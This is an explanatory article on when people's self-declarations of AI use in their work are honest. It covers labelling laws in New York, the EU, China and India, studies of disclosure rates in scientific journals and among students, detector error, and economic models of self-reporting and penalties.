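# When self-declared AI provenance produces honest disclosure and when it fails

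## What a declaration of AI use is and who has to make one

AI provenance is the part that artificial intelligence played in making a piece of work, such as a news article, a photograph, an advertisement or a school essay. It has become hard to judge from the work alone. Rijo (2026) notes in *AI disclosure label*, an overview of labelling in advertising, that image, video and voice models now produce material that most viewers cannot tell from a photograph or a recording. Platforms began to respond in 2023, when Google told election advertisers to disclose synthetic content depicting real people or events and TikTok gave its creators a label for AI-made posts. Governments followed in 2025 and 2026. Many of these rules depend at some point on people saying whether AI made or helped make the work, and whoever asks often has little other evidence. How reliable the answers are depends on what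 people lose by admitting AI use and what they risk by hiding it.

A *declaration* is a statement by the person or system responsible for a work about whether and how AI was used to make it. In *detection*, a reader or a software classifier trained on human and machine examples infers AI use from features of the finished text, image or sound. In *automatic recording*, the AI tool writes a mark into the file as it creates it. The mark may be a watermark, which is a faint pattern that software can read but people do not notice, such as Google's SynthID. It may also be signed metadata, which is a note attached to the file with a cryptographic signature that exposes later changes. The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes a widely used standard for such notes.

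People can remove the marks that identify a file as AI-generated, and classifiers can only estimate whether it is. People can also lie in a declaration, but a declaration can cover AI use that leaves no trace in the file, such as when a model outlines an argument and a person writes it up.

Google's advertising systems use all three. In July 2026, by Rijo's account, Google introduced a setting in which the advertiser states whether an ad contains AI material. In the programming interfaces of two of its products, the setting is a field with the values "is synthetic" and "not synthetic", and an advertiser who has chosen one cannot later clear the field. Google's own generative tools write SynthID and C2PA marks into the ads they make, whatever the advertiser answers, so Google can identify a false "no" about an ad made with those tools. If the ad came from a tool that leaves no marks, Google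 has only the advertiser's answer and perhaps a classifier's estimate.

### Two kinds of rule

Google's setting is an example of a *duty to declare*, a rule that allows AI use but requires people to state it. An advertiser who answers "yes" can still run the ad, with a label.

A *pledge of non-use* forbids AI and requires the reporter to attest that they didn't use it. For example, a fiction magazine might refuse AI-written stories and make each author tick a box saying that no AI wrote any of the text. The question on the form may have the same wording as Google's, but an author who honestly answers "yes" here admits to breaking the rule, and the magazine rejects the story.

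An AI user who answers honestly loses less under a duty to declare than under a pledge. Under a duty to declare, they lose only what comes from readers, buyers, reviewers or platforms valuing declared AI work less. This loss is the *cost of declaring*, or D. Under a pledge, they lose whatever they applied for and may also be punished. Almost nobody who has used AI will both submit and admit it, so nearly all the stories the magazine receives carry the same answer. The pledge may still deter authors who don't want to sign a lie, but the editor cannot tell from the ticked boxes which of the remaining authors lied. Scientific journals and conferences have rules of both kinds. The four legal mandates described below are all duties to declare.

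### Four possible outcomes

A yes-or-no question about AI use can end in four ways.

| | Reporter says "AI" | Reporter says "no AI", or stays silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Work made with AI** | Truthful yes | Concealment |
| **Work made without AI** | False claim of AI use | Truthful no |

*Concealment* means knowingly omitting or denying AI use that a rule requires someone to declare. A shopkeeper who says no AI was used, unaware that the designer used an image generator, is not concealing it, though the customer is just as misinformed. The threat of punishment will do little to correct a mistake the shopkeeper doesn't know about.

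People can have ordinary reasons for falsely claiming AI use. A cautious author may tick "yes" after using only a spell-checker. Someone who wants the public to disbelieve a genuine recording can post it with an AI label.

Honest disclosure means few errors in either direction, not a large number of declarations. Suppose people post 1,000 pictures on a site, 400 of which come from AI tools, and the site receives 400 declarations of AI use. If 250 of the declarations are true and 150 are false, then 150 AI pictures have gone undeclared, and 300 of the 1,000 answers are wrong even though the totals match. A rule that frightened everyone into saying "yes" would end concealment but produce 600 wrong answers, and viewers would learn nothing from the labels.

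This counting works only if the rule defines what "AI use" covers. Retouching, translation and grammar correction all run on AI models today, so without a definition two truthful people may answer differently about the same retouched photograph.

### Checks and penalties

An *audit* is a check of a declaration against other evidence. The enforcer may pick cases at random or because something looked wrong.

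The *detection probability*, q, is the chance that somebody finds a given act of concealment and acts on it. If a platform examines one upload in ten and recognises half of the undeclared AI use in those uploads, it finds 5 percent of concealment. If it acts on one in five of the cases it finds, q is 1 percent.

The *penalty*, F, is what a reporter loses when an enforcer finds concealment, beyond D, the loss from being known to have used AI. An illustrator whose picture would sell for 500 euros as handmade and 200 as AI-made has a D of 300 euros. If the marketplace discovers that she hid the AI and closes her account, F is the loss of the account. F excludes the 300 euros because she would also have lost that by telling the truth.

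A *false positive* is a truthful declaration that a checker judges to be false. For example, a student writes an essay herself and says so, but a classifier flags it. This differs from a false claim of AI use, in which the reporter's own statement is wrong.

### The main legal mandates in December 2026

Four laws now in force show how differently governments have filled in these terms. The greatest contrast is in whether anybody tests the answer.

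New York's rule on "synthetic performers" in advertisements took effect on 9 June 2026. A synthetic performer is a computer-made figure that is meant to look like a human performer and that viewers would not recognise as any particular real one. Under the bill text, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2025), a business that produces or creates an ad for its goods or services must conspicuously disclose a synthetic performer in the ad itself if it has "actual knowledge" of one. The rule exempts audio ads, ads that use AI only to translate a human performer's words, and ads for films, games and similar works that use the synthetic performer in a way consistent with the work.

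The penalty is $1,000 for a first violation and $5,000 for each later one. Huamani (2026), in *Ads in New York must now label AI-generated 'synthetic performers'*, reports that the main advertising trade association opposed the law because it would create uncertainty about compliance, while the actors' union SAG-AFTRA was its biggest supporter.

The text has almost nothing on checking. It names no enforcer and leaves open what counts as a single violation. This matters a good deal for F, because $5,000 is trivial to a national brand if it applies per campaign but not if it applies per showing. The law also exempts the newspapers, broadcasters, streaming services and billboards that carry the ads, so it gives nobody between the advertiser and the audience a reason to ask questions. Because the duty depends on actual knowledge, an advertiser may be safer not asking its agency how it made the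 pictures.

**European Union.** The AI Act is the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Its Article 50 requires *providers*, which develop AI systems or market them under their own name, to make those systems mark their output in a machine-readable form. *Deployers*, the people and organisations that use the systems professionally, must tell the public about two kinds of AI-generated or AI-altered content, according to the consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 50*. The first is deepfakes, which are images, audio or video that resemble real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The second is text that informs the public on matters of public interest.

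A deployer cannot rely on the provider's hidden mark. According to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, a page of official answers, people must be able to perceive the disclosure without any special tool, no later than when they first encounter the content. The page also says that the Act does not cover private use. Someone who makes a deepfake for fun and posts it on social media has no duty under the Act, but someone who regularly earns money that way does. A company is responsible for its employees and for freelancers working under its control. In advertising, the duty usually falls on the agency rather than its client, according to an Austrian industry guide that Rijo cites. New York's statute puts the duty on the business selling the product, so an ad shown in both the EU and New York may have a different declarant in each.

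The rule on text has a wide exception. Text needs no label if a human has reviewed it or an editor has exercised control over it, and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The European Commission says the review must address the substance of the text, and that a spell-check does not count. But the publisher is the first to judge whether its review qualifies, and does so in private. Readers therefore cannot tell whether an unlabelled article was written without AI or was written by AI and approved by an editor.

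Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, and deployers do not have to label older content. Under an amending regulation, which Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) reproduces in full, providers whose systems were already on the market had until 2 December 2026 to add the machine-readable marks. The regulation did not change deployers' duty to disclose.

No public authority receives or approves a deployer's disclosure before publication. Enforcement comes afterwards, mainly from national market surveillance authorities. The Commission's AI Office has exclusive charge of certain providers, including those that build a system on their own general-purpose model. Its exclusive charge covers deployers only if they belong to the same undertaking as the provider. Fines for breaching Article 50 can reach 15 million euros or, for a company, 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover,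 whichever is higher, according to the amended penalty chapter in Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII*. The law also directs member states to consider the interests of smaller firms. The maximum F is thousands of times New York's, but q is still unknown because the duty is only four months old.

China's labelling measures, in force since 1 September 2025, require anyone who publishes AI-generated content through an online platform, including ordinary users, to declare it and use the platform's labelling function (Article 10, in AGORA's unofficial English translation, *Measures for Labeling of AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, 2025). The article also prohibits maliciously deleting, altering, concealing or fabricating labels, so it covers some false claims of AI use as well as concealment.

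Platforms do the first round of checking. They first look for a hidden label in the file's metadata, and if it shows that AI made the content, they tell viewers so. If they find no hidden label but the user has declared AI use, they tell viewers that the content *might* be AI-generated. If there is neither a label nor a declaration, but the platform detects traces of AI generation, the notice says that the content is *suspected* of being AI-generated. The platform thus treats a user's declaration as weaker evidence than a hidden label, even when the user is admitting to AI use. The measures let an AI service provide output without a visible label if the user asks for it, but the service must first explain the user's duty to label and must keep logs for at least six months. Investigators can use those logs as evidence against a user who falsely denies using AI.

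The measures set no fines and refer violations to other laws. Regulators have used the measures on a large scale. TechNode (2026) reported a campaign against unlabelled AI content in which authorities penalised 13,421 accounts and removed more than 543,000 items. The violations included invented stories and impersonation of public figures, so the totals do not show how often regulators punish a missing label alone. Companies have so far faced milder action. When inspectors found breaches in the video editor CapCut and two other apps, China Daily listed summonses, orders to correct the problem and warnings.

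Most AI labelling in China does not depend on anybody's honesty. MLex reported that, on the first anniversary of the rules, Beijing's internet regulator counted 597 billion items labelled when they were generated and a little over 800 million labelled during distribution. Users' declarations could presumably have contributed only to the second figure. The gap between the two figures does not measure concealment, because people leave much of what they generate unpublished.

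**India.** The government notified amended rules on online intermediaries on 10 February 2026, and they took effect ten days later, according to the law firm Nishith Desai Associates. Of the four, they place the heaviest checking duty on platforms. The duty applies to social media platforms with more than five million users (LexisNexis, 2026) and covers AI-generated images and videos. Before a post goes live, the platform must ask the user whether the content is synthetic, verify the answer, and label the content if it is synthetic (SCC Online, 2026). The legal publisher Chambers describes verification as a duty to deploy "appropriate technical measures" to test whether the declaration is accurate. Every declaration is therefore supposed to be checked, but the check is only as good as the platform's detection tools. After comments on an earlier draft, the final version excluded routine and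 good-faith uses, according to Mondaq.

The main sanction falls on the platform. Indian law normally shields platforms from liability for what their users post. In a written answer to the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of parliament, the government said that intermediaries which fail to meet their obligations under these rules lose that protection and can be prosecuted. The answer predates the amendments, but the new duties are part of the same rules, and SCC Online singles out platforms that knowingly allow or promote AI content in breach of them. For a large platform, losing the protection could cost far more than any fixed fine. Uploaders face this threat only indirectly, through whatever the platform does to users whose answers fail the check. Platforms therefore have good reason to label doubtful cases too, which will include some content from people who truthfully answered "no".

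## How often people declare AI use when they must

Scientific journals offer the best evidence of how often people declare AI use, because thousands of them require authors to declare it and anyone can check the published papers. In the largest count, *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge* (2025, also published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*), He and Bu collected the AI policies of 5,114 leading journals and the records of 5.2 million papers they published between January 2021 and June 2025. About 70 percent of the journals had a policy in January 2025. Of these, 3,556 allowed AI but required a declaration, 27 banned it, and two allowed it without a declaration.

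He and Bu used word frequencies to estimate how much AI writing the papers contained, because language models use some words more often than people do. They counted the adjectives in a large group of abstracts and calculated which mixture of human and AI writing would best explain the counts. The estimated AI share rose steeply from 2023, about as fast in journals with a policy as in journals without one.

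That result has little bearing on honesty. Nearly all of these policies allow authors to use AI but require them to declare it, so a journal whose authors all used AI and all declared it would show the same rise.

He and Bu searched the full text of a smaller sample for declarations. Of 75,172 papers published since 2023, only 76 (0.1 percent) stated in the methods or acknowledgments that AI had helped with the writing. The sample includes papers whose authors used no AI and had nothing to declare, so the share among papers with AI writing is more informative. In the first quarter of 2025, 0.43 percent of papers carried a declaration, and He and Bu put the estimated share of AI writing at about 40 times that, which works out to roughly 17 percent. So about one in 40 papers with signs of AI use (2.5 percent) declared it.

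Even 2.5 percent probably understates how many authors answered truthfully when a journal asked. Some journals collect the declaration in a cover letter or on the submission form, where readers never see it. Nearly a third of the journals had no policy when He and Bu first checked, and others may have adopted one too recently to affect papers already in print.

Still, the policies don't seem to have prompted many public declarations. About 70 percent of journals had a policy, and two thirds of the 76 papers appeared in those journals, which is close to what one would expect if the policies had no effect. The comparison is rough because some journals publish far more papers than others.

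### What authors tell editors

In April 2024, BMJ Group, which publishes medical journals, began requiring authors who submit manuscripts to answer a question about AI use. In *Authors Self-Disclosed Use of Artificial Intelligence in Research Submissions*, AlFayyad, Zeegers and colleagues examined the answers for 25,114 manuscripts submitted to 49 of the group's journals by November of that year. Authors declared AI use in 1,431 of them, or 5.7 percent. Most of those who declared it said they had used AI to improve their writing.

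The disclosure rate rose from 4.5 percent in April to 7.3 percent in October, according to a MedPage Today story reposted in Awesome Capital's *How Often Researchers Disclose Use of AI in Their Papers* (2026). The story also reports a similar rise at the 13 journals of the JAMA Network, another medical publisher, from 1.71 percent in August 2023 to 5.97 percent in October 2025. Authors also used AI more over those years, so the higher rates could reflect more use, more honesty or both.

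The measured rate of declared AI use at *JAMA Network Open* depends heavily on where someone looks for the declaration. In *Factors Associated With Author and Reviewer Declared Use of AI*, Perlis, Flanagin and colleagues found that authors declared AI use in 4.1 percent of manuscripts submitted to the journal between September 2023 and May 2025. In *Rising Prevalence of Detected AI-Generated Text in Medical Literature*, Wolfrath, Patel and colleagues (2026) searched the acknowledgments of 7,251 articles that the journal published between January 2022 and March 2025. Only 15, or 0.2 percent, mentioned a language model that had helped with the writing.

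The twentyfold difference has several ordinary causes. More than a year and a half's worth of the published articles predate the journal's rule. Wolfrath and colleagues excluded AI used for analysis or figures, and they searched for chatbots by name, so they would have missed an author who named only Grammarly. Across the JAMA Network, editors rejected manuscripts with declared AI use at a higher rate than others, so fewer of them reached print. Some declarations may have stayed in the submission system and never been published. A count of published statements is therefore a poor guide to what authors told the editors.

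Wolfrath and colleagues also ran every article through Originality.AI, a commercial detector, which flagged 195 as containing more than 10 percent AI text. Six of those 195 (3.1 percent) included a declaration of AI use. That is close to the 2.5 percent that He and Bu's ratio implies, though unlike He and Bu, Wolfrath and colleagues matched declarations to individual papers.

The American Association for Cancer Research (AACR) requires authors to declare AI use in its journals. *Quantifying and Assessing the Use of Generative AI by Authors and Reviewers* (Evanko and Di Natale) reports that a detector flagged 23 percent of the abstracts submitted to ten of those journals in 2024. *AI Tool Detects LLM-Generated Text in Research Papers and Peer Reviews* (Price, 2025) quotes a *Nature* report that fewer than 25 percent of authors disclosed their AI use. That figure seems to come from the first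 half of 2025, when the detector flagged the abstracts of 36 percent of 7,177 manuscripts and authors declared AI use in 9 percent of all submissions. Nine is a quarter of 36, but those totals don't show whether the manuscripts with declarations were among the flagged ones.

### Students and social platforms

In the 2023/24 academic year, a lecturer at the London School of Economics twice asked the students on a management course whether they had used AI for their assessed work. Of 219 students, 17 percent declared in the first round that they had. In the second round, 55 of the 182 students who had answered "no" changed their answer to "yes", which raised the share to 42 percent (Hoang, Schulte and Horozoglu, 2025, *Analytical Report*).

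The students' later answers can be compared with their first ones, so this case needs no detector. Ninety-two students eventually declared AI use, and 55 of them (60 percent) had denied it the first time. Some students who answered "no" both times may also have used AI, so the first round may have missed even more. The report does not explain why the 55 changed their answers. They may have understood the question better, or they may have taken the second request as a sign that the lecturer suspected something.

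A widely repeated figure from King's Business School in London is hard to interpret because sources differ on which students it covers. According to QS Insights Magazine, a 2024 study there found that 74 percent of students who used AI did not declare it, although they had to fill in a form that asked about it. *Why students don't disclose AI usage (and how faculty can address it)*, an article by the software vendor Trinka, reports instead that up to 74 percent of students failed to complete the AI declaration on their coursework coversheet. That figure could include students who had not used AI and skipped the declaration because they thought it did not apply to them.

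Staff on a course at the University of Cape Town had a better experience. Every student completed the AI declaration form, and only a handful seemed dishonest. But the staff were judging from the assignments and the forms, so they would not have noticed a student who hid AI use well.

Declaration rates on social platforms are harder to obtain. An auditor can upload AI-made files, leave the declaration box unticked and count how many the platform labels anyway, but this tests the platform's own checks rather than how often ordinary users tick the box. Measuring users' honesty would require a sample of their posts whose origin is known from other evidence, such as the hidden marks that some AI tools write into files. That sample would miss users who strip out the marks, and they are probably among the least likely to declare.

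### How errors in the estimates distort the gap

Each of these gaps compares a count of declarations, which is fairly reliable, with an estimate of actual use, which is less so.

| | Declared AI use | Estimated AI use | Source of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and Bu, early 2025 | 0.43% of papers | About 17% | Word statistics |
| Wolfrath and colleagues, 2022–2025 | 0.2% of articles | 2.7% of articles | Detector |
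| AACR journals, early 2025 | 9% of manuscripts | 36% of manuscripts | Detector |
| AlFayyad and colleagues, 2024 | 5.7% of manuscripts | 50–76% of researchers | Surveys |
| Hoang and colleagues, 2023/24 | 17% of students | At least 42% | Second declaration |

A detector can miss AI text or wrongly flag human text, and these errors can raise or lower the measured declaration rate, depending on how the researcher calculates it. Suppose 100 of 1,000 manuscripts contain AI text and ten of those carry a declaration, so the true rate is 10 percent. The detector catches 50 of the AI manuscripts, including five with declarations, and wrongly flags nine of the other 900, for a total of 59 flags. A researcher who counts only the declarations on flagged manuscripts, as Wolfrath and colleagues did, gets 5 out of 59, or about 8 percent. One who divides all declarations by all flags, as in the AACR comparison,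 gets 10 out of 59, or about 17 percent.

Wrong flags could make the declaration rate in the JAMA Network Open study look much lower than it was. In the months before AI writing tools became popular, Originality.AI flagged between 0 and 2.2 percent of articles, and most of those flags were probably mistakes. If it wrongly flagged 2 percent of articles throughout the study, about 145 of the 195 flags would be false, leaving about 50 real cases. With six declarations, the rate would then be 12 percent instead of 3, and most AI use would still be undeclared.

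The AACR's detector made far fewer such errors, wrongly flagging 0.22 percent of 18,467 abstracts from before ChatGPT's release. At that rate, about 16 of the roughly 2,600 flags in early 2025 would be false. Missed AI use is a bigger concern, because it would make the 25 percent figure too high.

Detectors also miss some kinds of use more than others. In the JAMA Network Open study, the detector did not flag nine of the 15 articles with a declaration. Their authors may have used AI too lightly to reach the 10 percent threshold, or the detector may have failed. If light users declare more readily than heavy users, a study of flagged papers mostly covers the group less likely to declare.

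Word statistics estimate the share of AI writing in a large group of papers but cannot identify which papers contain it, so He and Bu could not check whether any particular author had failed to disclose AI use. They acknowledge that the formulaic prose of some technical fields and the phrasing of non-native English speakers can resemble AI text. Scientists who have picked up adjectives common in AI text from reading other papers would also raise the estimate. He and Bu repeated the analysis with three other methods and saw similar trends, though the agreement was weakest with ZeroGPT, a detector that assesses texts one at a time.

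The BMJ comparison relies on surveys in which 50 to 76 percent of researchers say they use AI in their work. A researcher who used a chatbot for one paper out of five would answer "yes" to the survey but would have to declare it on only one manuscript. Part of the gap between 5.7 percent and the survey figures therefore comes from comparing manuscripts with people. The survey range also depends on which surveys are included. A preprint of the study, *Authors self-disclosed use of artificial intelligence in research submissions*, gives it as 28 to 76 percent.

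People also underreport AI use in surveys, which biases the results in the opposite direction. *Research*, an article in the newsletter The Cheat Sheet, describes a study of nearly 1,400 undergraduates in Vietnam in May 2023. The study estimated that they used AI to cheat almost three times as much as they admitted.

None of the detectors or word counts can show whether an author had to declare AI use. Evanko and Di Natale could not distinguish text that AI had written from text that it had translated or edited. Many journals exempt some AI translation or editing from disclosure, so a flagged paper with no declaration may still comply with the rules.

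### How much of the silence is concealment

An author conceals AI use only if they know they must declare it. Some authors who don't declare it sincerely believe they have nothing to report, so even a perfect measurement of the gap between actual and declared use would give only an upper limit on concealment.

Disclosure rules leave authors plenty of room to believe they don't need to declare their AI use. Matsubara (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Use in Medical Writing*, notes that many journals want a declaration when AI helps to "create, review, revise, or edit" a text but not when it checks grammar and spelling. An author who pastes a paragraph into a chatbot and asks for better English may get back corrected verbs, a new sentence order and a sharper claim. The author could consider this a grammar check that needs no declaration, even if an editor would call it revision.

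Editors also disagree about which AI use authors must declare. Lingard, Driessen and Oswald (2025), in *The Blurred Thresholds of AI-Use Disclosure*, interviewed 18 journal editors, most of them in medical education. All agreed that authors must declare substantial use, but they drew the line in different places, and one called it "a very gray line". Nearly half did not know how authors were asked about AI in their own journal's submission system. When editors are this unsure what a rule covers, some authors may break it without intending to deceive.

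The same problem arose at SODA 2027, a leading algorithms conference. William Kretschmer, who served on its programme committee, writes in *On AI Disclosures* (2026) that its declaration rule looked sensible but was too vague to be useful. Only a few well-meaning authors gave enough detail to help a reviewer. But vagueness does not explain everything he saw. At least 12 of the 42 papers he handled were low-quality and relied heavily on AI. One submission went beyond any reasonable reading of "light editing". Its authors admitted that a language model had written all of it, that they had never read it, and that they wanted to see whether it would get past human referees.

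Writers see less need than readers do to disclose AI use. In *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?*, Fang, Wen and Lee (2026) gave 727 people in the United States a short description of a text that someone had written with AI. Each person imagined being either the reader or the writer and said whether disclosure was necessary. The descriptions varied in how much the writer had directed the AI, how much of its text the writer kept unchanged, whether the writer could have written the text without AI, and how much effort the writer had made.

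When writers had given the AI little direction, their odds of calling a declaration necessary were about 80 percent lower than the readers'. If half of the readers wanted a declaration, about one writer in six would agree. When the writer had a clear plan and steered the AI towards it, the researchers' model implies that the gap nearly vanished. The disagreement was therefore largest for the texts readers most want to know about, those in which the AI had taken the lead.

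Nobody in the experiment had anything to lose by answering "necessary", and the descriptions said only that AI use was not explicitly forbidden. Fear of a penalty therefore cannot explain the difference. Fang and colleagues suggest a self-serving bias, in which people credit themselves with a good result and underrate the help they had. An author with this bias could leave out a good deal of AI use without knowingly lying.

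Authors may also forget what the AI contributed. *AI Disclosure with DAISY* (Ahmetoglu, Constantinides and Cox, 2026) describes an experiment by Zindulka and colleagues in which people wrote and developed ideas alone, with AI, or with a mixture of the two. A week later, they often misremembered whether a sentence or idea was theirs or the AI's, and they made the most mistakes when they had mixed the two. Scientists often work on a paper for months with several co-authors, and the one who fills in the disclosure form may never have known whether the others used AI.

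### What happens when the question is clearer

DAISY is an online form that Ahmetoglu and colleagues built to deal with both problems. Instead of asking one open question, it lists six activities, including brainstorming, coding, drafting and language editing. The author marks the level of AI help with each activity as none, low, medium or high and can add details. The form then generates a statement that the author can edit.

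The researchers asked 31 academics to choose a paper they had helped to write and draft a declaration for it, first unaided and then with the form. They scored each declaration on whether it contained six items that publishers ask for, such as the name of the tool and why it was used. The average rose from 1.90 items to 4.42 with the form. Only 16 percent of the unaided declarations said where in the paper the author had used AI, compared with 81 percent of those made with the form.

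Part of this gain is automatic, since the form supplies wording that an author would otherwise have to think of. Everyone also used the form second, after one attempt from memory. The researchers couldn't check whether the fuller statements were more accurate, because they had no record of what the authors had done.

The individual cases are more persuasive. One author's unaided statement mentioned only grammar edits with ChatGPT. Using the form, the same author also reported that AI had drafted or rewritten some text and generated or revised several figures or tables. Another first thought no declaration was needed, then realised while answering the questions that AI translation and advanced grammar tools might count. In an earlier design session, a professor said she would never think to declare language improvements, then recalled asking AI for catchy titles. None of them faced an audit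 or a penalty, so the questions alone brought out the extra use.

Other participants in the design sessions knowingly left out details. Several preferred to keep their statements general, or to mention AI only if it had played a substantial part, because they worried about what readers would think. One participant noted that "used to improve grammar" could hide much more extensive use. A better form does little to prevent such omissions, because these people already understand the question.

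### Telling a misunderstanding from a lie

A journal could test why authors fail to declare AI use by randomly assigning them one of four versions of its form. Half would see a general question about AI use, and half would see a list of specific activities. Within each half, some authors would also read that the journal checks a sample of answers. The list should help authors who misunderstand the general question, while the warning should affect those who are lying because it raises their risk of being caught. If the list alone led to many more declarations, most of the missing ones were probably due to misunderstanding or forgetting. If the warning alone did so, most were probably due to concealment.

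The second round at the London School of Economics shows why the two changes have to be separate. By asking again, the lecturer gave students another chance to think about what counted and also showed them that someone was paying attention.

The direction of the errors also helps distinguish confusion from lying. Confused people should make mistakes both ways, with some declaring a spell-checker and others omitting a chatbot, while liars who want to avoid the consequences of declaring will only omit. In the BMJ data, 12.7 percent of the authors who declared AI use named a writing assistant, mainly Grammarly, and some of them may have been overcautious, declaring help that others would think too minor to mention. But a self-serving bias also pushes honest people towards omission, so a pattern of omissions alone does not prove that people lied.

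When judging whether a single author was dishonest, it helps to know exactly what they denied. A blank box could be an oversight, and an author who answers "no" to "Did you use AI?" may have a narrow idea of what counts as AI. A "no" beside "A chatbot drafted at least one paragraph of this paper" is much harder to explain innocently when the chatbot's log contains four paragraphs of the discussion section, dated the week before submission.

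## The economics of reporting on yourself

An author who understands the question and knows that they used AI still has to decide whether to say so. Economists have studied decisions like this since the late 1960s, mostly with polluters and other lawbreakers in mind. They use models to work out how large a penalty must be before a person is better off telling the truth.

*Crime and Punishment* (Becker, 1974; first published in 1968) treats crime as an ordinary choice. A person commits an offence if they expect to gain more from it than from spending the same time and money on something else. The expected cost of punishment is its size multiplied by the chance of getting it. Suppose a factory owner can save money by dumping waste, inspectors catch one dumper in four, and the fine is $4,000. Dumping then costs an average of $1,000 in fines, so an owner who thinks only about averages will dump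 if it saves more than that.

An enforcer can reach the same average penalty with different combinations of fine and detection rate. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Public Enforcement of Law*, point out that a $10,000 fine with a 10 percent chance of detection has the same expected cost as a $4,000 fine with a 25 percent chance, but the larger fine lets the state spend less on inspections. At the extreme, this argument favours the largest possible fine and very few inspections. But nobody can pay more than they own, and a rare, ruinous fine puts a heavy burden on people who dislike risk. Becker also noted that people with judicial experience commonly believe that changing the chance of conviction affects crime more than changing the punishment does.

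### A discount for confessing

In Becker's model, offenders are punished only if someone catches them. *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (Kaplow and Shavell, 1994) adds the option of reporting oneself. A person first decides whether to commit a harmful act and, if they do, whether to report it. Someone who reports pays a fixed sum, r, and the enforcer investigates no further. Someone who stays silent is caught with probability q and then pays a larger sum, s. Reporting costs no more than silence, on average, if r ≤ qs.

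The enforcer sets r at or just below the expected penalty. In the factory example, r could be $990. An owner who has already dumped waste then does better by confessing, but dumping is only slightly more attractive than before, because it costs $990 for certain instead of $1,000 on average. An owner who would save only $600 by dumping still has no reason to do it. If the enforcer cut r to $400, every dumper would still confess, but that owner would start dumping.

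Suppose 300 of 1,000 factories would each save more than $1,000 by dumping, and each inspection costs $200. Without confessions, inspectors visit 250 factories, spend $50,000 and catch about 75 dumpers. With confessions, the 300 dumpers come forward, so inspectors visit only 175 of the other 700 factories and spend $35,000. The dumpers pay roughly $300,000 in total either way, but each now pays a known amount instead of facing a one-in-four risk of losing $4,000. In the 1991 working paper that preceded the article, Kaplow and Shavell show that people who dislike risk would pay somewhat more than the average fine for that certainty.

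The 175 visits uncover no dumping, but the inspectors have to keep making them because nobody would confess without the threat of inspection. Kaplow and Shavell observe that if inspections are sometimes wrong, everyone the enforcer punishes for a false report is innocent, since the guilty have all confessed.

Arun Malik independently analysed self-reporting for pollution that depends partly on chance in *Self-Reporting and the Design of Policies for Regulating Stochastic Pollution* (1993). In his model, self-reports let the regulator audit less often but make it impose penalties more often, so they save money only if audits are expensive compared with imposing penalties. Kaplow and Shavell reach a similar result when they add the cost of processing payments. In the factory example, each confession saves an average of $50 in inspections but requires processing a payment every time instead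 of one time in four, so the scheme saves money only if processing a payment costs less than about $67.

Self-reporting also saves little when the enforcer watches everyone anyway. A police officer has to be at the roadside whether or not some drivers have announced that they will speed. Similarly, a platform that scans every upload for hidden AI marks does no less scanning when uploaders honestly declare AI use, although viewers can learn from those declarations about AI use that the scan misses.

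### When declaring is the cheaper choice

Someone who has used AI under a duty to declare faces the second of Kaplow and Shavell's two choices. If they declare it, they lose D, the cost of declaring. If they conceal it and nobody finds out, they lose nothing. If an enforcer does find out, they lose D after all and pay the penalty F as well. Concealment therefore costs q(D + F) on average, and declaring is at least as cheap if

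D ≤ q(D + F).

This is the same inequality as r ≤ qs, with D as the price of confessing and D + F as the total loss on being caught. Moving the D terms to one side and dividing by q gives the smallest penalty that makes honesty pay:

F ≥ D(1 − q)/q.

Suppose declaring AI use costs an illustrator D = 100 euros. A penalty of about 67 euros is enough if q is 0.6, but it must be 900 euros if q is 0.1 and 4,900 if q is 0.02. The total loss on being caught, which is the penalty plus D, must be at least D/q, or 5,000 euros in the last case.

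Laws often fix the penalty in advance, so it can be more useful to solve the same condition for q, which gives q ≥ D/(D + F). New York fines an advertiser $1,000 for a first undisclosed synthetic performer. If disclosure would cost a brand $10,000 in sales and the fine is the only penalty, concealment pays unless the state catches at least 91 percent of cases. For a shop that would lose only $100, catching 9 percent is enough. A flat fine is therefore least effective against the advertisers who would lose the most by disclosing. By contrast, the EU's ceiling of 3 percent of turnover rises with the size of the company.

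Under a pledge of non-use, D is larger, so the penalty has to be larger too. If a magazine that bans AI pays $500 for a story and q is 0.1, the penalty for a false pledge would have to be at least $4,500.

People can also declare some of their AI use and hide the rest. Kaplow and Shavell cover this possibility in a model with several harmful acts, where an offender may confess to a milder act than the one committed. In their model, the best scheme reserves the maximum penalty for lying, adds no further penalty for those who told the truth, and checks people more often the less they admit to.

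In the case of AI, suppose admitting heavy use costs an author 100 euros, admitting light use costs 40, and anyone caught lying loses 1,000 in all. If audits always reveal the truth, the journal can deter lying by auditing 10 percent of the authors who declare no AI use and about 6 percent of those who declare light use. It never needs to audit those who declare heavy use, because they have no heavier use to hide. A journal that audited only papers with declarations would skip the group it should audit most often.

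### How AI use differs from pollution

The classic model covers acts that do harm and that the enforcer wants to reduce, but under a duty to declare, the only offence is failing to declare, and the enforcer mainly wants the information.

The closest precedent is a model of pollution reports in Evans, Gilpatric and Liu's *Regulation with Direct Benefits of Information Disclosure and Imperfect Monitoring* (2009). In this model, a report can be useful even if the firm pollutes as much as before, because people who know their water is contaminated can treat it or avoid drinking it. The regulator taxes the emissions that firms report and fines them for any unreported emissions found in an audit. A higher tax makes firms pollute less but also report a smaller share of what they emit.

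The best tax depends on how much harm disclosure removes. If it removes none, the regulator should set the tax so high that nobody reports anything, and rely on fines. If it removes all the harm, the best tax is zero, and the regulator can get honest reports with very few audits because firms have almost nothing to gain by lying. Many AI labels are probably closer to the second case, since a synthetic picture of a flood does much less damage when everyone who sees it knows it is synthetic.

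A legislator who followed this reasoning would not charge people for declaring AI use, and the duties to declare described earlier carry no charge. But the audience still imposes D, which works like a tax that the legislator cannot repeal. Evans and colleagues count a similar effect, a fall in a firm's market value, among the costs it may face when its emissions become known.

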